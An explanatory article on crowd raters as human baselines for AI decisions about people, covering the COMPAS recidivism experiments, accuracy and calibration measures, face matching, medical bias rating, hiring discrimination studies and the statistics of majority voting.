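# Crowdsourced Human Raters as a Baseline for AI Decisions About People

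## Human baselines, crowd raters and the recidivism cases

A human baseline is how well people do on a task, which researchers compare with how well an AI system does on the same task. A score such as "65 percent correct" means little without knowing how often people get it right. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing people and AI systems under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

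Many human baselines come from crowd raters, people who sign up on an online platform and judge cases for pay, usually without professional training in the task. An AI system described as "as good as people" or "less biased than people" may therefore have matched or beaten only a few hundred such workers. The meaning of the claim depends on who the workers were, what they saw, how the researchers combined their answers, and what the researchers counted as correct.

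### Three uses of a baseline

The most familiar use of crowd raters is to compare their accuracy with a system's. Both judge the same cases, and researchers score them against a criterion for the right answer, which can be a recorded outcome, an expert's decision or the view of a population. Julia Dressel, who studied court software as an undergraduate with the computer scientist Hany Farid, told Popular Science, in *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, that they could find no research showing that such tools beat human judgement. So they asked, "what's the baseline for human prediction?" Their crowd's pooled answers were right in 67 percent of cases and the court tool's in 65.2 percent, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

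Researchers also use baselines to compare bias. They measure how answers or errors differ between groups of the people being judged, such as Black and white defendants, and check whether the gap is larger for the system or for the human raters. A gap in a tool's errors is a reason for concern, but it does not show that a court would do better without the tool, because the human judgement that replaced it might have the same gap. The human raters' gap can also depend on who the raters are. Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, found that showing photographs together with race labels changed the predictions of female raters but not male raters.

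In the third use, the crowd supplies the answers that a model is supposed to match. This is common where no recorded outcome exists. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, used a language model to grade the assistants' responses and compared its grades with those of 468 online workers, who assessed 900 responses about five times each. The model, OpenAI's o3, had an agreement coefficient of 0.583 with the average human score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Individual workers had a coefficient of 0.320 with the average of their fellow workers. The researchers did not treat the workers' grades as ground truth, and when they read through the disagreements, they tended to side with the model.

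Careless crowd raters make an AI system look better when both are scored for accuracy, because they lower the human score. They make it look worse when the crowd's answers are treated as the correct ones, because the system then loses a point for each case it gets right and the crowd gets wrong.

### How a crowd study runs

For years, researchers usually recruited crowd raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where businesses and researchers paid people for small online tasks. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026), after supplying human data for 21 years (TechRepublic, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, 2026). The main recidivism experiments all used it, so nobody can now repeat them with the same pool of workers. Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, is one alternative.

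Researchers then decide who may take part. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of language models' decisions under imperfect rules, required raters to be at least 23 and have work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. Seven workers judged each of 1,200 scenarios, which gave 8,400 human decisions. They read the same instructions as the models and differed only in answering with buttons instead of structured text.

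Dressel and Farid divided 1,000 real defendants into twenty sets of fifty. Twenty raters judged each set, so the study needed 400 raters and produced 20,000 answers, twenty for each defendant.

Each rater reads a vignette, a short written description of a person. Mallari and colleagues reprint the template, and with invented details it would run roughly as follows:

> The defendant is a 27-year-old man charged with felony cocaine possession. He has three earlier convictions as an adult. His juvenile record contains one misdemeanor charge and no felony charges.

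A short explanation of the offence follows. In one version of the study, the first sentence also gave the defendant's race. The rater then answers yes or no to whether this person will commit a crime within two years. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, asked for a probability of arrest instead. Their raters first chose one of six bands, from almost certainly not arrested to almost certainly arrested, and then one of five values within the band. The scale left out exactly 50 percent so that the researchers could turn every answer into a yes or a no.

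In the original experiment, raters learned after each case whether they had been right and saw a running total of their accuracy. Mallari and colleagues left this feedback out of their two main studies because they worried it would make performance vary over the session.

Pay gives raters a reason to try. Dressel and Farid paid $1.00 for the fifty cases and a $5.00 bonus to anyone who reached the accuracy target. Mallari and colleagues raised the base to $1.50 and paid the same bonus to raters who were at least 65 percent accurate. They expected the task to take ten minutes, or $9 an hour without the bonus and $39 with it.

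Attention checks catch people who click without reading. Both teams mixed three questions with obvious answers into the cases. One question stated California's nickname and then asked whether California has a nickname. A single wrong answer removed a rater from the data, so the human baseline includes only people who passed every check. In the first main study by Mallari and colleagues, 236 of the 1,836 people who finished the task failed a check, or 13 percent. In the second, in which each person judged sixty profiles, 635 of 2,235 failed, or 28 percent.

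Finally, researchers turn the answers into a result. They can score each rater separately and average the scores, or they can combine several raters' answers to each case into a pooled judgement, for instance by majority vote. This choice can define the baseline. For *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), researchers recruited 517 people on Prolific and had each problem attempted twenty times. Scores varied widely, and the researchers thought this often reflected effort more than ability, so they defined "human" performance as the 80th-percentile score on each problem. That is a defensible way to describe an engaged person, but it sets a higher bar for the AI system than the median would.

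Readers can judge such choices only if the report discloses them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in AI model reports, lists the details to report, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had. It also calls for a brief justification if the statistic used to summarize human results is neither the mean nor the one used for the model.

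### COMPAS and the Broward County data

The defendants in these experiments come from a public file that journalists built to examine COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool that US courts use and Equivant, formerly Northpointe, owns. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses defendants' answers to 137 questions asked after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. It produces a score from 1 to 10, labelled "Low" for 1 to 4, "Medium" for 5 to 7 and "High" for 8 to 10.

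For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 people with pretrial assessments, since the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to court records up to April 1, 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. To analyze the scores' errors, the journalists dropped everyone with less than two years of follow-up information, which left 7,214 defendants.

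Recidivism, or reoffending, meant a new arrest within two years. ProPublica counted offences that led to a jail booking and left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court hearing. Dressel and Farid asked their raters whether a person would commit a crime, but the data record arrests. A rater who correctly predicts a crime that the police never detect is therefore marked wrong.

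That mismatch matters most for comparisons of bias. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out that arrests depend on where and how police work, so an algorithm that looks fair on these records may not be fair when judged by actual offending. They also list clerical errors, recidivism rates that vary spuriously with time, and data from only one county. Even so, COMPAS was the second most used dataset in the fairness research they surveyed, with 81 uses. Despite these flaws, one clear advantage of the dataset for comparing a crowd with a tool is that both are scored against the same recorded outcomes.

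### Measures of performance

The table below shows ten invented defendants, each judged by ten raters. The second column gives the share of raters who answered "yes, this person will reoffend".

| Defendant | Share answering yes | Majority vote | New arrest within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.8 | yes | no |
| D | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.6 | yes | no |
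| F | 0.4 | no | yes |
| G | 0.3 | no | no |
| H | 0.2 | no | no |
| I | 0.1 | no | no |
| J | 0.0 | no | no |

**Accuracy** is the share of correct predictions. The majority vote is wrong about C, E and F, so its accuracy is 70 percent. A rater who always answered "no" would reach 60 percent, because six of the ten had no new arrest. That figure rises as reoffending becomes rarer. Lin and colleagues used one dataset in which only 11 percent of defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime, so always answering "no" would be right 89 percent of the time.

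The **false positive rate** is the share of people without a new arrest for whom the prediction was "yes". Here it is two out of six (C and E), or 33 percent. The **false negative rate** is the share of people with a new arrest for whom the prediction was "no". Here it is one out of four (F), or 25 percent. Both rates depend on the cut point. If a "yes" required more than 75 percent of the votes, only A, B and C would be predicted to reoffend. The false positive rate would fall to 17 percent and the false negative rate would rise to 50 percent. Accuracy would stay at 70 percent, so two judges can be equally accurate but differ in how often they make each kind of mistake.

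The **AUC**, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen person who does not. It does not depend on a cut point. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the vote shares put 21 of them in the right order. The exceptions are C above D, C above F and E above F. The AUC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average. Northpointe's rule of thumb, which ProPublica quotes, is that an AUC of 0.70 or above is satisfactory.

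**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often the event happens. Raters who answer yes or no don't state probabilities, so Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, used the share of yes votes as a probability. Among defendants A to E, the average share is 0.8, but three of the five had a new arrest, a rate of 0.6. Among F to J, the average share and the actual rate are both 0.2. This crowd is well calibrated at the low end and overconfident at the high end, though five people per group are far too few to test calibration properly.

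The **Brier score** measures the error in the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a new arrest and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

A lower Brier score is better. Defendant C contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and defendant B contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The ten squared errors add up to 1.60, so the score is 0.16. Someone who said 0.5 for everybody would get 0.25. Halving every share in the table would worsen the Brier score to 0.19 but leave the AUC unchanged, because the defendants would stay in the same order. Bansak prefers the Brier score for comparing forecasts because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability he or she believes. Accuracy and AUC lack this property.

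ProPublica's counts show how much the choice of measure matters for COMPAS. In the figures below, as in ProPublica's analysis, a "Medium" or "High" score counts as a prediction of reoffending.

| | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 45% | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 45% | 23% |
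| False negative rate | 37% | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those with a medium or high score | 61% | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's headline figure, that COMPAS was right 61 percent of the time, comes from the last row and covers only the people COMPAS rated as higher risk. Later studies compare a crowd's accuracy with a different figure, COMPAS's overall accuracy of 65 percent.

The tool is about equally accurate for the two groups, and a medium or high score means roughly the same thing for both. Its false positive rate is much higher for Black defendants, and ProPublica based its charge of bias on that gap. Researchers disagree about whether the gap shows bias. Bansak cites work showing that such gaps arise mathematically when a single cutoff is applied to groups whose underlying risks differ, as the arrest rates in the second row suggest they do here. Human raters who ignored race and held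 every defendant to one standard could also produce a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, so such a gap alone does not show that the raters are prejudiced.

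## What a crowd's judgement can stand in for

The Broward County file records an outcome for every defendant, so researchers can mark each rater's answer right or wrong. Many judgements about people have no such record. Nobody can look up whether an applicant deserved an interview or whether a medical answer was biased. In these cases, researchers usually use the decisions of professionals or the opinions of a wider public as the criterion, and judge the crowd by how closely it matches the one they chose.

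### Outcomes, experts and populations

When the criterion is a recorded outcome, the raters are forecasters. A good score on cases whose outcomes they could not have known is evidence for relying on them, despite their lack of training. Dressel and Farid provided this kind of evidence when they measured how accurately a crowd predicted recidivism.

When the criterion is an expert's decision, the crowd is a cheaper substitute for a professional. The crowd and the experts have to judge the same cases, and the crowd should agree with an expert about as closely as a second expert would. Without the second expert, a researcher cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from the crowd's error, because two experts might have disagreed just as much.

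Experts also make decisions that are not forecasts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, discusses this as the "omitted payoff" problem. Sentencing judges consider retribution and deterrence as well as risk, so they may jail someone who seems unlikely to reoffend. A crowd that forecasts arrests accurately will disagree with that decision, although neither the crowd nor the judge has made a mistake.

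When raters stand in for a population's views, they serve as a sample of that population and do not have to be correct. Their answers should be distributed as the population's are, so if 30 percent of the public would object to a decision, about 30 percent of the raters should too. The best evidence of this is a match with a representative survey or with the population's behavior. A majority vote is a poor summary because it reduces a 70–30 split to a single answer.

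A crowd can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same case. Suppose an applicant has spent two years out of work, and people with such gaps do as well in the job as anyone else. Most of the public might still see the gap as a bad sign, and most recruiters might reject the applicant for it. Raters who shared this view would represent the public accurately and agree with the recruiters, but they would underestimate how well the applicant was likely to do in the job.

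### Problems with recorded outcomes

An outcome in a database is also a flawed criterion, though it looks like the firmest of these. Arrest records like Broward's miss undetected crimes, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this gap varies with place and time, for instance when a police force gains or loses resources. Raters who are equally good at predicting who offends could get different accuracy scores in two counties only because one police force catches more people. The reviewers put more trust in outcomes that do not depend on policing, such as whether a defendant turns up in court.

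A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend only if a judge releases that person, and an employer learns how well an applicant works only after hiring them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants and the police later arrest 15 of the 60, a rate of 25 percent. Nobody knows what the other 40 would have done. The rate for all 100 would be 25 percent if the police would have arrested a quarter of those 40, but 39 percent if they would have arrested 60 percent of them. A crowd's accuracy on the 60 does not show how accurate its forecasts are for the 40, who may be the people a court most needs to judge correctly.

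One way to estimate how often jailed defendants would have been arrested if released is to give each of them the arrest rate of released defendants with similar files. That only works if the judge saw nothing important that the file leaves out. Judges do see such things, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and gang tattoos.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues took a more careful approach in a 2018 study of bail cases, which courts had assigned at random to judges who differed in leniency. Lenient judges released some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the outcomes of those releases helped the team estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released more people. The team still had to simulate outcomes under different assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

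Economists at Monash University and elsewhere avoided part of the problem in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) by following up applicants whether or not anyone had rated them highly. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. About a year later, they looked the applicants up on LinkedIn and found roughly 80 percent of them. Their main outcome was whether a person had a new job or role.

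Checking evaluators' judgements against whether applicants got a new job covers applicants whom an employer would have turned away, but it measures whether another employer liked them rather than whether they do the work well. If employers in general favour men, an evaluator who also favours men will look more accurate than one who does not.

### Reliability, validity and attenuation

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. For raters, it usually means how closely different people's scores for the same cases agree. Validity is the extent to which the scores measure what the researcher wants to measure. Raters can agree closely and still be wrong together, so reliability does not establish validity. Poor reliability does limit how strongly scores can correlate with anything else, because random error weakens the relationship. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

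Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The "true" correlation is the one the two sets would have without random error.

In the Monash study, four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the recorded interviews of 1,019 applicants. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool analyzed only transcripts. The recruiters did not know they were in an experiment or that an AI tool was scoring the same applicants. All four recruiters scored a random sample of 100 applicants, and their scores on that sample had a correlation of 0.66 with one another. The correlation between the recruiters' scores and the tool's was 0.43.

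The tool is a fixed program that gives the same transcript the same score every time, so we can first assume its reliability is 1. The true correlation is then 0.43 / √(0.66 × 1), or about 0.53. If the tool's reliability were only 0.8, the correlation would be about 0.59. Random error among the recruiters therefore explains some of the disagreement, but much of it remains. The recruiters and the tool seem to have been measuring partly different things.

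The same arithmetic limits how well a crowd's ratings can correlate with a recruiter's. Even a perfectly reliable crowd that captured everything the recruiters agreed on would have an expected correlation of only √0.66, or 0.81, with a single recruiter. For a single crowd rater with a hypothetical reliability of 0.30, the limit would be √(0.66 × 0.30), or about 0.44. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then be close to the best possible result, even though it looks poor, and averaging several raters would raise the limit.

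The correction assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all four recruiters undervalue the same kind of answer, their shared mistake raises their agreement, and the formula counts it as part of the truth. Consistency within one rater can be similarly misleading. The recruiters' scores for the later interview questions correlated above 0.80 with their scores for the first question, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the tool. Avery and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which the first answer influenced how the recruiters judged the rest. Adding the later questions barely improved the recruiters' forecasts of who would find a new job, but steadily improved the tool's.

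The AI tool's forecasts were better overall than the recruiters', though neither were good. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-point higher chance of a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for a recruiter's score. With both scores in the same model, the figures were 6.8 and 0.9 points, a difference that was significant only at the 10 percent level. The AI score alone explained about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job.

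No crowd raters scored these interviews, but if a crowd had reproduced the recruiters' scores exactly, it would have passed the test for replacing experts and still been a weak forecaster.

The tool's developers trained it to imitate experts, using more than 125,000 interviews each scored by two or three of them, yet it forecast better than the four recruiters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar result from Kleinberg and colleagues, whose model was trained to predict judges' decisions but did better than the judges at reducing crime. One plausible explanation is that such a model learns what experts have in common and leaves out much of each expert's inconsistency.

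Any judgement about fairness also depends on whether the recruiters or the tool is taken as the standard. Men made up 59 percent of the interviewed applicants, 63 percent of the recruiters' top quarter and 48 percent of the tool's. The tool favours women if the recruiters are the standard, but the same figures show the recruiters favouring men if the tool is. The LinkedIn outcomes cannot fully settle which standard is right, because they depend on other employers' decisions.

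### Lay raters beside professionals

Face matching is a useful task for comparing lay people with professionals because the researchers know whether two photographs show the same person. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no more accurate than students, and on a standard test they did no better than the general population. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to training or length of service.

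Passport officers check lists of possible matches that face recognition software produces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, untrained participants made identification errors on more than half of such lists. Officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better.

Some professionals do have an advantage over untrained people. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares students with highly trained forensic examiners and with "super-recognizers", who have exceptional natural ability. On a difficult test with pairs of photographs, students scored 82 percent, examiners 90 percent and super-recognizers 97 percent. On lists of candidates like those that passport officers check, students scored 46 percent, examiners 69 percent and super-recognizers 76 percent. There were only seven super-recognizers, and their lead over the examiners was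 not statistically significant. An untrained crowd could replace the passport officers with little loss of accuracy, but would be much less accurate than the examiners.

Two similarly accurate groups can also give a researcher different data. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used all of a seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognizers' answers clustered at the confident ends. This makes little difference to a yes-or-no decision, but it matters if someone wants to turn the ratings into probabilities.

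A larger study compared people with algorithms. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, examined how far human and algorithmic judgements of facial similarity agree. They tested nearly 4,000 participants' ability to recognize faces and compared their similarity judgements with those of six commercial and open-source systems, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). The algorithms agreed most with the ablest participants. Those participants matched the algorithms at least 15 percent more often, depending on the model, according to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*

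Agreement with an algorithm is not the same as accuracy. If people were judged able because they agreed with an algorithm, their agreement could not then count as evidence that the algorithm was accurate. Dobolyi and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring ability with a separate test. Their result means a system could comfortably beat the average participant but only equal the best ones. CU Boulder Today reports that agreement also sometimes differed between Black and white faces, and that the pattern varied by system. A baseline for one system and one set of faces may therefore not hold for another.

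In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) studied a medical task with no answer key. They had people check the answers of Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, for bias related to race, gender, income and other traits. They analyzed 17,099 ratings from 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 consumers. The consumers came from US survey panels and had no professional training in medicine or health equity.

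The two groups of experts did not always agree. On a set of 240 questions, some ordinary and some written to provoke biased answers, physicians reported bias in 7.8 percent of ratings and equity experts in 22.0 percent. On the study's own collection of adversarial questions, the rates were similar, at 14.1 and 12.6 percent. A researcher who wants a crowd to match expert judgement on the mixed set would first have to choose between physicians and equity experts.

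Pfohl and colleagues took the majority answer within each group and found that consumers reported bias more often than either of the other groups. They suggest that consumers may bring a broader range of perspectives, or may report bias as a precaution when a question calls for knowledge they lack. In the first case consumers are finding problems that experts miss, but in the second they are raising false alarms. The study had no ground truth, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

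Agreement within the groups was also hard to interpret. It was modest on Randolph's kappa and generally poor on Krippendorff's alpha, two statistics that correct for chance. To see how they can differ, suppose two raters each flag 10 percent of answers at random. They will agree 82 percent of the time, mostly because both say "no bias". Randolph's kappa is calculated with chance agreement on a yes-or-no question fixed at 50 percent, which gives 0.64. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated using how rare the flags are, which gives a value near 0. When a crowd study reports high agreement about something rare, the result may depend largely on which statistic was used.

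Experts can also miss errors they should catch. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged the answer, so a majority vote in either group would have passed it. A crowd could have agreed with the experts' pooled judgement here and been factually wrong.

### Lay raters beside real employers

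Researchers sometimes use a crowd to find out how people behave in real life, such as whether they discriminate when choosing job candidates. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran such an experiment at the University of Washington with 528 participants from Prolific. It mainly tested how biased AI recommendations affect people, but each participant first made a choice without AI advice.

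Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white men, and the other two were men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check, and the researchers discarded the 345 of 2,300 choices that included him. An attentive participant therefore chose either both white men and one of the other two, or one white man and both of the others.

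Without AI advice, the estimated chance of a majority-white choice was 49 percent for high-status jobs and 41 percent for low-status jobs. Neither figure differed significantly from the rate when the AI recommended both groups equally. Wilson and colleagues conclude that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, though the low-status figure supports this less clearly than the high-status one.

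Real employers behave differently. In *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers and varied the applicants' characteristics at random. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. In the experiment covered by HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* (2024), presumed white applicants received 9.5 percent more interview offers.

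Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements for new college graduates. In management occupations, Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men received 28 to 43 percent fewer callbacks than otherwise identical white men.

Sample size could explain part of the contrast. If each white candidate in the Washington experiment had been 2.1 percentage points more likely to be chosen than each non-white candidate, participants would have made a majority-white choice about 52 percent of the time. With a relative advantage of 9.5 percent, they would have done so about 57 percent of the time. Each participant made only one choice without AI advice, so the margin of error was at least four percentage points either way, too wide to detect the smaller effect. But the estimates fell below 50 percent, so chance would have had to more than cancel out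 the employers' pattern.

The absence of stakes is another possibility. Participants received $8.65 whichever candidates they chose and would never work with any of them, so unlike an employer, they had no reason to act on unease about a candidate. But stakes could also make an employer less likely to act on unease, since turning down a good worker is a loss. The experiment did not vary the stakes, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

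Participants also knew that researchers were watching. Wilson and colleagues told them that the study was about whether AI recommendations resemble people's and save time, and included a fifth candidate of another race, which helped to disguise the study's real purpose. But the résumés mentioned racial and ethnic organizations, and some participants took a test of their associations between race and status before choosing candidates, so many may well have guessed what the study was about.

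The Monash recruiters, who did not know they were in an experiment, gave Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants scores 0.14 standard deviations lower on average than other applicants. This is only weak evidence that knowing about an experiment affects raters' scores, because the two groups of applicants gave different answers in their interviews, whereas the Washington résumés were nearly equal in quality.

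Some of the gap may also come from differences between the crowd and employers. Most crowd raters are not recruiters, although hiring experience made no clear difference to the Washington participants' choices. Employers also vary widely. Kline and colleagues found that the fifth of firms with the most racial discrimination accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and they identified 23 companies that discriminated. Many employers may behave much like the Washington crowd, while a minority that the crowd does not represent raises the average level of discrimination.

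The kind of job is a less convincing explanation, because the high-status jobs in the Washington experiment included construction manager, industrial production manager and health services manager, and Braun and colleagues found those large gaps in management. How the participants saw the candidates seems more important. They had about a minute for each qualified résumé and saw all the candidates side by side. Fortune (2023) notes some research suggesting that a name's influence fades once people learn more about the person, but an employer put off by the name may never learn more. Participants also had to accept three of the four qualified candidates, which leaves little room for a mild preference to show.

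These explanations are hard to separate without giving the same résumés to crowd raters and to recruiters who do not know they are in a study. Aylin Caliskan, the Washington experiment's senior author, told the University of Washington that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get. Until someone makes that comparison, the crowd's equal rates are a poor baseline for judging an AI hiring tool. A tool that slightly favoured white applicants would look worse than the crowd, but it might be no worse than the employers who would otherwise decide.

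The participants' choices without AI advice also did not predict their choices with it. The estimated chance of a majority-white choice rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-white candidates.

A crowd's answers sometimes come close to how people really behave. In a separate part of the Monash study, Avery and colleagues recruited 606 Prolific participants whose skills or professions matched the advertised jobs and who said they would apply for them. Some imagined being invited to a live online interview, and others to record their answers alone. If an answer of 9 or 10 out of 10 counts as a yes, 69 percent of the first group and 47 percent of the second would have completed the interview. Among real applicants, 68 percent completed the live interview and 40 percent the recorded one.

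The cutoff at 9 makes the crowd look somewhat more accurate than it was. The average answers were 8.8 and 8.0 out of 10, which on their own suggest that most people would complete either kind of interview. The crowd still got the direction of the difference right. The raters were describing their own behaviour, they resembled the real applicants, and they had little reason to hide a dislike of recorded interviews. Someone choosing between a white and a Black candidate has more reason to be careful about how they answer.

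### When substitution is justified

On tasks with known answers, a crowd can replace professionals if both have taken the same test and the crowd scored about as well. Lay people met this condition against passport officers but not against forensic examiners. Given the results of Dobolyi and colleagues, researchers should also measure each rater's ability separately and compare the AI system with able raters as well as average ones.

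A crowd's judgement can stand in for a forecast only if the crowd can predict the outcome itself, preferably for people whom a court or employer would have rejected as well as for those it accepted. Agreement with professionals is not enough, because professionals can be weak forecasters, as the recruiters in the Monash study were.

When there is no answer key, a crowd can stand in for experts only if the experts agree among themselves and the crowd agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. In the medical study, the experts did not agree well enough on the mixed set of questions, so the study gives no basis for replacing their judgement with consumers' ratings on that set. Consumers are a reasonable choice for judging what patients will see as biased, provided that the panel resembles those patients.

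Before a crowd's judgement stands in for behaviour in real life, the crowd should reproduce a known result from the field, with similar people and similar cases. The Prolific participants in the Monash study roughly did this for interview completion. The Washington participants did not do so for racial discrimination in hiring, so their choices are evidence about paid raters in an experiment and should not stand in for employers' decisions.

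## The 2018 recidivism experiment and the effect of pooling votes

Court records show who was arrested again, so a crowd's predictions of recidivism can be checked without asking whether the crowd agrees with judges or represents the public. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used such records to compare a crowd with COMPAS and concluded that the tool was "no more accurate or fair" than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. The accuracy figure behind that conclusion comes from pooling the judgements of twenty raters for each defendant. Individually, the raters were less accurate than COMPAS, so the claim depends on pooling.

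### Design and results

Dressel and Farid drew their 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in the Broward County file, and 20 raters judged each one. Each vignette gave seven facts: age, sex, the current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanor, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanor charges. COMPAS had 137 pieces of information about each defendant.

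Dressel and Farid ran the experiment in two waves of 400 raters each. They left the defendant's race out of the vignettes in the first wave, then recruited new raters for the second and added race to the same descriptions. The two waves produced 40,000 answers in total.

Raters got feedback after each answer and earned the $5.00 bonus only if they got more than 65 percent right, which is about the accuracy of COMPAS. The median rater in the first wave scored 64 percent, according to Bansak, so at least half of that wave missed the bonus.

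The average rater in the first wave was right 62 percent of the time. Pooling the twenty answers for each defendant raised accuracy to 67.0 percent. In the wave that stated race, the pooled answers were right 66.5 percent of the time. COMPAS was right for 65.2 percent of the same defendants, and the difference between it and the crowd could easily be due to chance.

The crowd and COMPAS also made similar mistakes. Both had false positive rates close to 40 percent for Black defendants and below 30 percent for white defendants, according to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* False negatives were more common for white defendants. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* notes that both the raters and COMPAS predicted less reoffending among white defendants than the records show.

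Raters in the first wave did not know anyone's race, so the gap must have come from other facts in the vignettes, such as the number of earlier convictions. O'Malley, in notes on a talk by Dressel, concludes that the data already contain racial bias. That may be right, but the gap alone does not prove it, since different arrest rates can also produce a gap.

Telling raters a defendant's race barely changed the crowd's overall error rates. By Bansak's count, the false positive rate rose from 32.3 to 32.4 percent and the false negative rate from 33.8 to 34.7 percent. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) converted the votes to a ten-point risk scale. When raters knew defendants' race, scores for white defendants fell by about 0.16 points and scores for all other defendants rose by about 0.14. Different people voted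 in the two waves, so these small shifts may come from differences between the raters rather than from the information about race.

### How majority voting works

In a majority vote, the pooled judgement for each defendant is the answer that more than half of the raters chose. If 13 of 20 raters say a man will reoffend, the pooled judgement is yes, the same as if all 20 had said so. With 20 raters, votes can tie, so researchers need a rule for ties. One rule is to split them, which means counting half of the tied cases as right.

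Voting helps when raters are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently, because the mistakes then tend to cancel out. Suppose 20 raters are each right 62 percent of the time, and one rater's mistake on a case says nothing about whether the others will make it too. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

P(*k* right) = C(20, *k*) × 0.62^*k* × 0.38^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters from 20. Adding up the chances for 11 to 20 correct answers gives 81.0 percent. A tie has a chance of 9.7 percent, and half of that is 4.9 percent. The majority would therefore be right about 86 percent of the time.

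The same calculation for other crowd sizes gives these results:

| Independent raters, each 62% accurate | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 99% |

The real crowd of 20 reached 67 percent, slightly less than three independent raters would. The raters' errors cannot have been independent, which probably explains the shortfall. If the errors had been independent, a hundred raters could have predicted almost perfectly, from seven facts, whom the police would arrest over the next two years (bottom row), and those facts cannot plausibly contain that much information.

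### Shared errors and the effective number of votes

All twenty raters read the same vignette and brought similar ideas about crime to it. A 22-year-old with six convictions looks risky to nearly everyone. He may stay out of trouble because he has moved in with his sister and found a job, but the vignette does not mention either fact. Nearly every rater would then make the same mistake about him, and adding more raters would not correct it.

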